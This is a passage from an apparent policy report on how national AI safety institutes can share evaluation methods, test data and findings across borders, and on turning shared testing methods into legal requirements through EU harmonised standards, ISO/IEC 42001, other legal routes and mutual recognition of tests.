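3. The settings should suit the purpose, whether that is to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary performance.
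4. Quality checks belong in both the design and the results, even when money is short.
5. A report should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation.
6. Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
7. Results should be robust, with estimates of uncertainty and realistic test conditions.
8. Evaluators should consider different languages and cultures.

Institutes seem unlikely to object to any of these. Members left five harder questions open: whether a test should begin with a risk model (a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm), what to do first with limited resources, what information to share, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone.

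By July, members had proposed answers to three of the five. Canada's answer concerned what to share. France's institute addressed limited resources. It advises evaluators to ask first what decision the test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. It then advises them to run a light test, do more only if that test finds something, and state the limitations in their report. This is sensible advice for a small institute, but a light test with weak elicitation could miss a dangerous ability and lead the institute to stop too early.

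The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that the same weakness causes different harm in different products. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy. Evaluators should therefore access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, but isolate the test from live services. They should use tasks that match the product's purpose and grade both the outcome and the steps that led to it.

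Singapore suggests setting pass marks by listing the failures nobody would tolerate and requiring the developer to fix every one that appears. Other results can be compared with those of an earlier version, a similar product or a person doing the same job.

The more closely a test fits one product, the less useful its score is for judging any other. Testing in Singapore already tends to be product-specific. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), a report on a pilot with real applications, found that testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks except to check content safety in products for outside users. Singapore's institute lists comparability between systems as an unsolved problem and calls for shared reporting standards. That makes the question about templates more urgent, but none of the answers published in July addressed it. For now, institutes will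 find it easier to compare scores for models than for finished products.

### Tests that go stale or leak

Critics of common tests object that the tests become less useful over time. Models improve until they all score near the top, as they did on GSM8K. Questions can also leak into training data, so that a model reproduces an answer it could not have worked out. A test that ten governments rely on is especially vulnerable, because developers have more to gain by training for it. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft on AI testing invokes Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) includes preparing for leaks among its recommendations for benchmarks.

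This is a strong objection to sharing a fixed list of questions, but institutes can share a method without sharing the questions. They can agree on what to measure, the format, the scoring rules and the settings, while each keeps its own questions private or writes new ones. The Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk of leaks. NIST took this approach in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The programme begins with models that interpret images as well as text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

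When institutes use separate questions, a score of 40% on the British set may not reflect the same ability as 40% on the Korean set. The institutes can estimate the difference in difficulty by testing the same few downloadable models on both sets. If those models average 50% on the British questions and 44% on the Korean ones, the Korean set is about 6 points harder for them. Adjusting other models' scores by that gap is a rough correction, since a newer model may struggle with different things, but it is better than comparing the raw scores.

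Private questions are also harder for outsiders to check, and the Intercode puzzle with the wrong file name shows that even public tests contain errors. Private questions also don't stay private indefinitely, because an institute testing a closed model usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer may keep a copy. Institutes should replace their questions regularly and publish the old ones, so that other countries can at least inspect the questions behind earlier scores.

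## Moving test data, models and hazardous findings across borders

An institute can usually publish a set of test questions once it stops using them, but some test material can never lawfully leave the country. A test may contain customers' conversations, illegal images, pages from a textbook or instructions for growing a virus, and a different law restricts each of these. Letting a foreign colleague open a file over the internet often counts as sending it abroad.

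### Personal data

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. Transfers are simplest to countries whose data protection the European Commission has found adequate, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. For most other countries, the sender needs a contract with approved clauses and must check that local law won't undermine them.

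The same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains. Suppose a German company uses 5,000 real customer conversations to test whether its chatbot leaks private information, and an institute in Singapore wants to repeat the test. The company could replace the names with codes and keep the key. The EU's Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, did something similar when it sent coded shareholder comments to the consultancy Deloitte. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data*, the EU Court of Justice held that such data might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying people. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took the same approach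 in draft guidelines in July 2026.

This may not help with conversations, because a customer who mentions her job, her village and her illness is easy to find. If the recipient could realistically identify people, the data may count as personal for the sender too, according to the Austrian legal site eh.at. The company could more safely send its code and summary scores, with some invented conversations for trying out the code.

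Sending a model abroad can also mean sending personal data. In an opinion, the EDPB (2024) concludes that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. Newer guidelines presume that reusing data for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. That presumption may help an institute justify reusing the conversations, but it doesn't authorise transferring them to Singapore.

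China's rules for exporting personal data depend on how many people the data covers, counted from 1 January each year. According to Mondaq's *China clarifies requirements on personal information protection certification*, most companies need a standard contract or a certificate to export ordinary personal data on 100,000 people or more, and a government security assessment for one million or more. Sensitive data requires a contract or certificate even for one person, and a security assessment for 10,000 or more. A company could therefore export ordinary conversations with 20,000 Shanghai users without any of these procedures, but would need a security assessment if the conversations were medical. Mondaq's *China finalizes certification route for cross border data transfer* notes that smaller exports still require consent, notification and an impact assessment.

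A foreign regulator can't avoid these rules by ordering a company to hand over the data. Article 41 of China's privacy law, translated in Prighter's *Chapter III (Art. 38 - 43)*, forbids companies from giving personal data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The ban could affect the EU AI Office, which enforces a law, more than a British institute that only runs tests. Similarly, foreign rulings and administrative decisions have no automatic force in the EU, according to CADE's *New EDPB guidance clarifies data sharing with non-EU authorities*.

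### Sensitive data for bias tests

A tester usually needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups differently. The GDPR generally prohibits processing such data, along with data on health, religion and sexual orientation. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened it. The exception used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, but the new Article 4a also covers providers of other AI systems and models, as well as deployers.

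The company may use the records only if it can't correct the bias with other data, including synthetic data, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias. It also can't give other parties copies of the records or any other access to them, including by remote login.

If a Dutch developer tests its hiring tool on 3,000 applicants under Article 4a, a Korean institute can't see the applicants' records. It can receive the method, the code and the error rate for each ethnic group, if each group is large enough that individuals can't be identified. The institute could also send its own code for the developer's staff to run on the records. Synthetic records would be a poor substitute, because the developer could rely on Article 4a only if synthetic data wasn't good enough for the test. Explicit consent might provide a separate legal basis for sharing the records, but job applicants may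 not feel free to refuse.

### Illegal images

A tester who gets an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material may be committing a crime. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that the law blocked companies from running such tests or exposed them to significant legal risk, so developers couldn't tell when their safeguards failed.

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister make regulations that create a defence for authorised testers and set conditions, fees and penalties. The Act doesn't authorise anyone by itself. The minister's power, in force since 29 June 2026, also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

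The defence would apply only to offences under UK law. An authorised tester in London who sent the images to Seoul could therefore expose the Korean recipient to prosecution. Sending the model may also be illegal. Once section 72 of the Act comes into force, anyone in England and Wales who possesses or supplies a model adapted to create such images could face up to five years in prison, unless a defence applies.

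The EU's ban on systems that generate this material allows for defences under national law, and the 2026 regulation mentions red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A tester would still have to check the law in each member state.

Institutes can share the general method and the results, for example that 3 of 1,000 attempts got past a filter. They can't replace child sexual abuse images with synthetic ones, which are also illegal in many countries. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory showed that researchers can sometimes do this work without seeing the images. It searched LAION-5B, a huge public list of web images used to train AI, for digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and confirmed more than 1,000 matches with help from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

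### Copyright and trade secrets

A file that is lawful in one country can infringe copyright in another. Canada's institute could put the whole of "The Waste Land" in a test, for example, but the poem is still under copyright in Britain. British law lets researchers copy works for computer analysis in non-commercial research, but they can't share the copies without the copyright owner's permission. A British institute that tests whether chatbots reproduce newspaper articles could instead send a foreign institute its code and a list of the articles, and the foreign institute could obtain its own copies.

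Even well-known public tests can run into copyright problems. In January 2025 Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, disabled a copy of the MATH benchmark after a complaint from Art of Problem Solving, an education company.

Whether an institute can share trade secrets depends more on contracts. Developers give institutes unreleased models and internal documents on condition that they stay confidential, so the developer largely decides who else may see them. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that the British institute handles companies' proprietary information while the EU AI Office is a regulator. A company might show the British institute an unfinished safeguard but not want the EU office, which can fine it, to find out.

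Thurnherr and colleagues therefore suggest that the two bodies share methods and tools but work separately on evaluations that need very sensitive information or privileged access to models. Joint tests are possible if the developer agrees. The British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024, before its release.

### Export controls and classified findings

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They generally exempt information that is already public, but an author may need a licence to publish something new. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before he published research on how bird flu could spread between mammals. He got the licence. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether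 he had needed a licence. Publishing an AI biology test that contains detailed laboratory instructions could raise the same problem.

Governments can also restrict the model itself, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. A foreign institute might then have a legal test but no access to the model it needs to run the test on.

Classified findings are the hardest to share, because the recipient normally needs security clearance and the two governments need an agreement. The American benchmark of models' hacking abilities is classified, so most foreign testers can't see the questions. Governments also share more with some allies than with others. In October 2026 the British government proposed that information under a cybersecurity bill be shared internationally only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's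 *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. If Britain applied the same limit to AI test results, it would exclude Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, four of the Network's ten members.

| Barrier | Method and code | Summary scores | Synthetic data | Original material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Yes | Yes, for large groups | Yes, if it reveals no real person | With a legal basis for the transfer |
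| Sensitive data under Article 4a | Yes | Yes, for large groups | Yes, but a poor substitute | No |
| Illegal images | In outline | Yes | No, if it shows the same abuse | Only if the law in both countries allows it |
| Copyright | Yes, if the institute has the rights to the code | Yes | Yes, if it doesn't copy the work | With permission or a suitable exception |
| Trade secrets | Unless they reveal the secret | If the contract allows it | Usually | With the developer's consent |
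| Export controls | Yes, unless they contain controlled knowledge | Usually | Usually | With a licence |
| Classification | Only the unclassified parts | Only if unclassified | Only if unclassified | To cleared staff, under an agreement |

### Testing without moving the data

An institute that can't obtain a model can test it through the company that hosts it, either by sending questions over the internet or by giving the company software to run. This is cheap, but the company can read the questions, and the institute has to trust that the model it tests is the one customers use.

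A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer's hardware, can run the test without showing the questions to the developer or the model's weights to the institute. OpenMined, a non-profit, piloted this with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, using a small old model and harmless biology questions as stand-ins. An enclave takes extra engineering, and both sides must trust the hardware. They must also agree on who may read the model's answers, which could themselves be hazardous.

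Another option is to have the tester examine the data in a locked room or through a remote login that prevents copying. The weakness is that the data's owner controls the workspace. When the New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI let their lawyers and experts search its training data on two virtual machines. They had spent more than 150 hours searching when, in November 2024, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased their work on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original file names and folders.

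A secure room doesn't remove every legal barrier either. EU regulators treat remote access from abroad as a transfer, so the Singaporean testers might have to fly to Germany to read the customer conversations. Even in Germany, they couldn't read data held under Article 4a.

A trusted organisation can also keep a test secret and run it for everyone, so that regulators receive only the scores. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* suggests the Network's members for this role. It recommends publishing part of a test and hiding the rest. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard hidden ones, it has probably trained on the public ones. The institute warns that evaluators may have to hide most of the test, because developers can use published questions to generate practice material.

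Somebody has to pay for new test questions, but the organisation that holds them must be independent. That independence is at risk when an AI developer pays. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems from the research group Epoch AI, and could see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only after OpenAI had announced a high score. Epoch AI said it was keeping a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see.

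A redacted report is usually the easiest arrangement, since it mainly requires an editor who understands the danger. In May 2024 the British institute published results for five models under colour names. Readers learned that several had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, but not which ones. They also couldn't tell whether a redaction concealed a danger or protected a company from embarrassment. A second institute could read the full report and check whether the redactions are fair, if the developer and both governments agree.

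### How much should evaluators disclose?

An institute may be legally allowed to publish a finding that it would be wiser to keep secret. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argued in July 2026 that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default, because nobody can trust or compare results without knowing how the evaluator got them. Every report should state the test's purpose and method, the model and settings, the uncertainty, and any ties to the developer.

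The institute would withhold three things from the public: datasets with dangerous content, successful attacks on safeguards, and enough of the test questions to keep them out of training data. Instead of a dangerous dataset, an evaluator would publish how it built and checked the data, perhaps with synthetic examples. Trusted governments could receive more, including ways of defeating safeguards, and developers might need full details of the weaknesses in their models.

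The best argument for stricter secrecy is that publication is irreversible, while an institute can still release a withheld finding later. Details that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. A criminal could use a list of topics with a score for each to choose which model to ask about which weapon. The Canadian institute wants evaluators, before they share such results, to analyse what readers could infer from them, but evaluators can't know what other information a reader has.

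Sharing only with other governments also carries risks, since each additional institute that holds a secret could leak it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should withhold some kinds of information from the Network and decide on others case by case. Developers might also tell an institute less if they expected it to share the information with other governments.

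But secrecy also makes tests worse. A mistake like the wrong file name in the Intercode puzzle could go unnoticed for years in a secret test, and a foreign regulator who received only the score couldn't spot it.

Both sides would keep weapons instructions and working attacks from the public. They differ mainly on disclosing scores for particular topics and the names of the models, and on how much other governments should see. The Canadian default seems right for a test's purpose, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, because these details rarely help an attacker. The stricter view is more convincing for working attacks. The developer should normally receive those first. Other institutes should receive them after the developer has fixed the problem, or sooner if they need the details to protect people.

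### One biology test, part by part

Suppose Korea's institute asks for everything in the hypothetical British biology test. Nothing in the test is classified. It includes a study in which volunteers plan laboratory work with and without the model's help.

| Part of the evaluation | Main barriers | What London could send to Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and method | Hazardous details | Nearly all of it |
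| Testing software | Copyright in other people's code | Nearly all of it; the Inspect package is already public |
| Settings and prompts | Trade secrets, attacks on safeguards | The settings; working attacks normally after the developer has fixed the problem |
| Questions and marking scheme | Hazard, export controls | Harmless examples; the real questions only to vetted staff, with any licence required |
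| Passages from textbooks | Copyright | A list of references |
| The model's answers | Hazard, trade secrets | Grades and counts of each kind of failure |
| Volunteers' records | Personal data | Group results, or coded records if Seoul needs them |
| Model weights | Trade secrets, export controls | Nothing; Seoul should ask the developer for access |
| Overall scores | The agreement with the developer | The scores and their margins of error, if the agreement allows it |

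The institute could send the volunteers' records to South Korea without a special contract, because Britain has recognised South Korea's data protection as adequate since 2022. It would still have to tell the volunteers about the transfer and send no more than necessary, and group results would probably be enough.

The questions are the hardest part. Both countries belong to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials and knowledge that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Membership may make a licence easier to get, but it doesn't replace one. Textbook biology should need no licence, but step-by-step instructions for producing a listed virus might. The British institute should therefore ask the licensing authority before sending the questions.

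The parts Seoul could receive freely would let it run the British software on its own questions, but not judge whether the British questions were any good. Britain could invite two vetted Korean biologists to London to read the questions and watch the test. The vetting might take months, and the institute would have to check whether showing them the questions also required a licence. Seoul would also be relying on the judgement of two people.

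## Turning a shared technical standard into a legal requirement

No company has to use a shared method until a law, a regulator or a contract requires it, even if London and Seoul exchange everything they lawfully can. One way to create that requirement is to write the method up as a technical standard and then give the standard legal force. The European Union has an elaborate procedure for this, but for AI the procedure is more than a year behind schedule.

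### The European route

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated what a product must achieve and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act does the same for high-risk systems. Suppose a Dutch company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The Act requires the tool to be appropriately accurate but doesn't specify how to measure accuracy. A harmonised standard can fill that gap in four steps. The European Commission described them in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

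1. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards bodies. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced that request in 2025.
2. Experts draft the standard in a joint committee called JTC 21. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote, and outsiders can comment on drafts during a public enquiry.
3. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and its own request. For example, the requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people must be able to reproduce the tests. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
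4. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

The standard remains voluntary, so the Dutch company could prove compliance in its own way. But some manufacturers have little choice in practice. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. Otherwise it must pay an outside body to do the assessment.

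The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What exists and what is late

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. By late October 2026 they had published one of the standards the Commission had requested.

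| Subject | Position in late October 2026 | Presumption of conformity? |
|---|---|---|
| AI terminology, machine-learning framework, guidance on risk management, bias | International documents that CEN and CENELEC have adopted | No |
| Quality management | Published as EN 18286 | Only once the Official Journal cites it |
| Risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, conformity assessment | In development | Not yet |
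| General-purpose models | The Commission has not requested any standards | No |

The last row matters most for frontier models. Even if every government in Europe approved of the hypothetical British biology test, no harmonised standard in preparation could include it.

The drafts were flawed as well as late. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and criticised the requirements' level of detail, each standard's scope and how the standards fitted together. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) told JTC 21 to set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Most of them will probably miss that target too.

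Late standards are one reason the European Union adopted Regulation 2026/1744, the AI Omnibus, in July 2026. The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble also lists missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons.

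The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards and other support. The final text sets fixed dates instead (A&O Shearman, 2026). Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the duties will start then even if the standards aren't ready. The Commission could fill a gap by writing "common specifications" itself, which would also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance.

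The postponement also gave companies 16 more months to put high-risk systems on the market before the duties begin. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the Dutch company launches its hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, it could sell the tool to private employers for years without meeting the requirements.

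Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. Her main complaint, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, is separate from whether the standards are late. But she is right that setting a new date does not get the standards written. The amendment even adds to the work, because it requires the Commission to request further standards that would help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product laws together.

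### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

The Dutch company might already have a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international AI management standard. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, but the Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting this requirement because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's.

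ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, which an organisation considers in relation to its own objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The difference also caused trouble for the drafters, and the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, lists the definition of risk among the difficulties that the Commission's revised request was meant to resolve.

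| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act, Article 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is it for? | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| What is the aim? | To manage AI responsibly and meet the organisation's objectives | To make sure the systems comply with the Act |
| Who chooses the measures? | The organisation, which must justify leaving out any on the standard's list | The Act lists the subjects; the provider can scale them to its size |
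| What happens after release? | The organisation monitors its systems and improves its management | The provider must also monitor the product on the market and report serious incidents to the authorities |
| What does an assessor examine? | The management system | The quality management system, where the Act requires an outside assessment |

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI could affect individuals and society, but leaves it considerable freedom in how to respond to the findings. If the Dutch tool ranked older applicants lower, the company could record the problem, accept it for now and probably keep its certificate.

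The certificate also covers the company's management, and an auditor could grant it without testing the hiring tool. Under the AI Act, each high-risk system has to meet requirements such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight, however well the company is managed. The certificate is still useful, because the company can reuse many of its records, job descriptions and internal audits to comply with the Act.

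CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate standard to fill the gap. They adopted it on 12 July 2026 as EN 18286:2026 (prEN 18286 in draft), according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). It sets out a quality management system "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes", so it starts from the provider's legal duties, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation's goals. The chair of its working group comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms.

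A company should check that the Official Journal has cited EN 18286 before relying on it, since publication by CEN and CENELEC alone gives no presumption of conformity. Even after citation, the standard would cover only the quality management system. The Dutch company would still need to show that its tool was accurate, and the standard for accuracy isn't finished.

### Other ways to give a standard legal force

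A legislature can write a standard or framework into a statute. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, but Texas's 2025 AI law gives it some legal effect. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or with another recognised framework. Because the law refers to the latest version, NIST can change what companies need to do to avoid liability in this way without a vote in Texas. Naming a fixed version would prevent this, but the law would go out of date.

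Governments can also require a standard when they buy AI systems. For example, a ministry buying chatbots can make ISO/IEC 42001 certification a condition of the contract. This is quick and usually needs no new law, but a company that doesn't want the ministry's business can ignore the condition.

In China the state approves national standards and decides which are compulsory. The content-labelling standard is compulsory, while GB/T 45654-2025, which covers the security of generative AI services, is only recommended. But a company whose chatbot must pass the official security assessment has a strong reason to follow the recommended standard.

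The EU uses codes of practice in place of standards for general-purpose models. Marcelin notes that the Commission presents its code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but the 2026 amendment states that codes do not give a presumption of conformity. Codes are much faster to produce, though. Independent experts wrote the one for general-purpose models in under a year, while the first harmonised standard for the AI Act took more than three years.

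| Route | What a company gains by following the text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| European harmonised standard | A presumption of conformity, after citation | Slow |
| Framework named in a statute | Whatever the statute offers, such as a defence | Can go stale, or change without a vote |
| Government contract | Permission to bid or supply | Affects only suppliers |
| Mandatory Chinese standard | Compliance with a direct legal duty | Fits one country's system |
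| EU code of practice | Help in showing compliance | No presumption |

The same standard could take several of these routes at once. A published standard for biology tests could be a contract condition in Britain, a recognised framework in Texas and part of a code in the EU, with a different legal effect in each place.

### What crosswalks can and cannot prove

A company that already follows one framework will want to know how much of another it has covered. NIST publishes crosswalks for this purpose, including one between its AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The two documents both deal with responsibilities inside the organisation, and the match looks like this:

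| NIST framework, Govern 2.1 | ISO/IEC 42001, clause 5.3 |
|---|---|
| The organisation documents the roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for managing AI risks, and staff understand them | Top management assigns responsibilities and authority for the relevant roles and communicates them within the organisation |

The two texts match well, and a company could probably use one document for both. But a clear chart of who reports to whom might satisfy NIST's wording even if nobody on it could stop a product launch. The ISO clause specifically mentions authority, so an auditor might ask who has it.

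A crosswalk compares texts, so it can't prove that the company complies with either one, and it doesn't bind a regulator. If the Dutch company sent its national authority a completed NIST crosswalk, the authority could reply that neither text gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

Chains of crosswalks are weaker still. In 2023, Singapore and NIST matched AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, to NIST's framework. A company could use NIST's framework to link AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, but different parts of an item in NIST's framework may match the other two documents. Comparing the first and last documents directly is safer, as is marking each row as a full match, a partial match or a gap. The table also needs to list each document's version, because a revision to either can make a row wrong.

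### The duty to use international standards

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits how governments write compulsory requirements for products. Under Article 2.4, a government that needs such a requirement must use relevant international standards as a basis for it, if they exist or are nearly complete.

The agreement makes an exception for standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Legitimate aims include national security, preventing deception, and protecting health, safety and the environment. Article 5.4 contains a similar rule for conformity assessment. The agreement does not cover specifications that governments write for their own purchases.

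The WTO's Appellate Body applied this rule in 2002, when it ruled against an EU regulation that allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines", because the regulation contradicted an international food standard. Peru, which exported a different species, had to show that the international standard would serve the EU's aims, and it succeeded.

Another country could make the same complaint about AI and ask why Europe needed EN 18286 when ISO/IEC 42001 already existed. The EU has a better answer than it had in the sardines dispute, because ISO/IEC 42001 was not written to show that a product complies with a law and is therefore arguably inappropriate for that purpose. The EU could add that harmonised standards are voluntary and that Article 2.4 covers only compulsory rules, although the agreement's code for standards bodies contains a similar duty. It is also unclear how far an agreement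 about goods applies to a chatbot used over the internet, which looks more like a service.

### Who writes the standards?

Standards bodies are private organisations, but the EU Court of Justice held in the *James Elliott* case in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Critics object that companies therefore help write the rules that will bind them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 54 of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%, while 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025).

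The Commission cites a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be accurate, because the companies' share in the first count would fall from 55% to 38% if the 24 consultants were counted as independents. Some experts may also not have replied to the questionnaire. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

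The Commission also argues that industry should have a central role, because the work needs technical knowledge and companies will be the main users. This is reasonable for questions such as how to measure a model's error rate, but less reassuring where a weak standard would save companies money. The EU funds groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. The consumer group ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' ETUC €366,000, for standards work on all subjects. But the Commission acknowledges that these groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

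Another long-standing complaint is that standards bodies generally charge for the texts. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in reading harmonised standards overrides the commercial interest in charging for them. A job applicant whom the Dutch tool rejected could therefore ask the Commission for any standard the Commission had cited. The ruling doesn't help anyone obtain drafts or ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission has not cited for the AI Act.

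Corporate Europe Observatory wanted more than the finished texts, and complained to the Ombudsman that the public couldn't see the committee's minutes or find out who employed the experts and who the consultants' clients were. The Commission replied that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so the Court's ruling doesn't cover them, and that disclosing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might extend to such documents.

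The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable, reviews their work properly and is trying to involve civil society. Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had asked the Commission to use the means it has to encourage standards bodies to open up their procedures. She made several suggestions, but the Commission doesn't have to follow them. Publishing the names of the experts' employers seems the easiest place to start, because it would hardly affect CEN and CENELEC's sales, while making their drafts free might reduce them.

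The hardest objection, on value judgements, comes from *Inclusive AI governance*, in which Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) accepted that putting fundamental rights into a product safety law might look like a new challenge for harmonised standards. Its safeguards are a review before a standard is cited, the right of the Parliament and member states to object afterwards, and a checklist under which a standard should not interpret the law.

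That last safeguard is difficult to apply to the hiring tool. Suppose it shortlists 30% of younger applicants and 24% of equally qualified older ones. If a standards body decides whether this gap is acceptable, it is interpreting discrimination law. The standard could instead specify only how to measure the gap and leave the judgement to regulators and courts, as it should, but the company would then get much less of the certainty it wanted from a harmonised standard.

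## Accepting another country's tests and audits

A developer that has proved its model safe in one country may have to prove it again in another, unless the second regulator accepts the first country's evidence. Governments have long had arrangements for accepting each other's evidence in aviation, medical devices and computer security, with mixed results.

### What a regulator can accept

Suppose the British institute has run its biology test on a new model, and the Korean regulator would rather not repeat the work. The regulator could accept the test report and use the British results to make its own decision. It could accept the testing body, which would let a British laboratory test models against Korean rules. It could accept a certificate and rely on the British conclusion that the model passed. Or it could recognise the whole British regime as equivalent and allow any model that is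 lawful in Britain, but that would make little sense because Britain has no general AI statute to recognise.

Agreements often combine these. An EU–Swiss protocol published by the Council of the European Union covers reports, certificates, authorisations and conformity marks from recognised bodies, as well as manufacturers' own declarations.

| What the regulator accepts | Competence | Methods | Evidence | Mistakes and withdrawal |
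|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | A laboratory it knows, or one with accreditation (a formal check of competence) | Comparable with its own | The full report and logs | It makes the decision, so it can simply disregard a bad report |
| Testing body | Accreditation, with regular reassessment | Its own rules | Access to the body's files | Rules on the body's liability, and power to suspend it |
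| Certificate | Confidence in the authority that supervises the issuer | An agreed method and pass mark | A summary, with the rest on request | Agreement on who pays, quick notice of withdrawals, and a right to refuse |
| Whole regime | Confidence in the other country's regulators and courts | Rules that give the same protection | Regular reviews of enforcement | A right to suspend recognition |

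Liability is worth considering in advance, because a product may harm people who live far from its tester. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German body, TÜV Rheinland, was certifying its quality system. The fraud came to light in 2010, and courts were still hearing claims against TÜV Rheinland more than a decade later. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that a certifying body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, but had to act on signs that something was wrong.

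### What the law allows now

The AI Act lets foreign testing bodies do the work of European ones under two conditions. The EU must have an agreement with the body's home country, and the body must either meet the Act's requirements for European testing bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 39*, a page with the amended text. Even then, the Act provides only that such bodies "may be authorised". The European Commission's *Recital 127* presents accepting foreign bodies as a way to honour the EU's commitments at the World Trade Organization.

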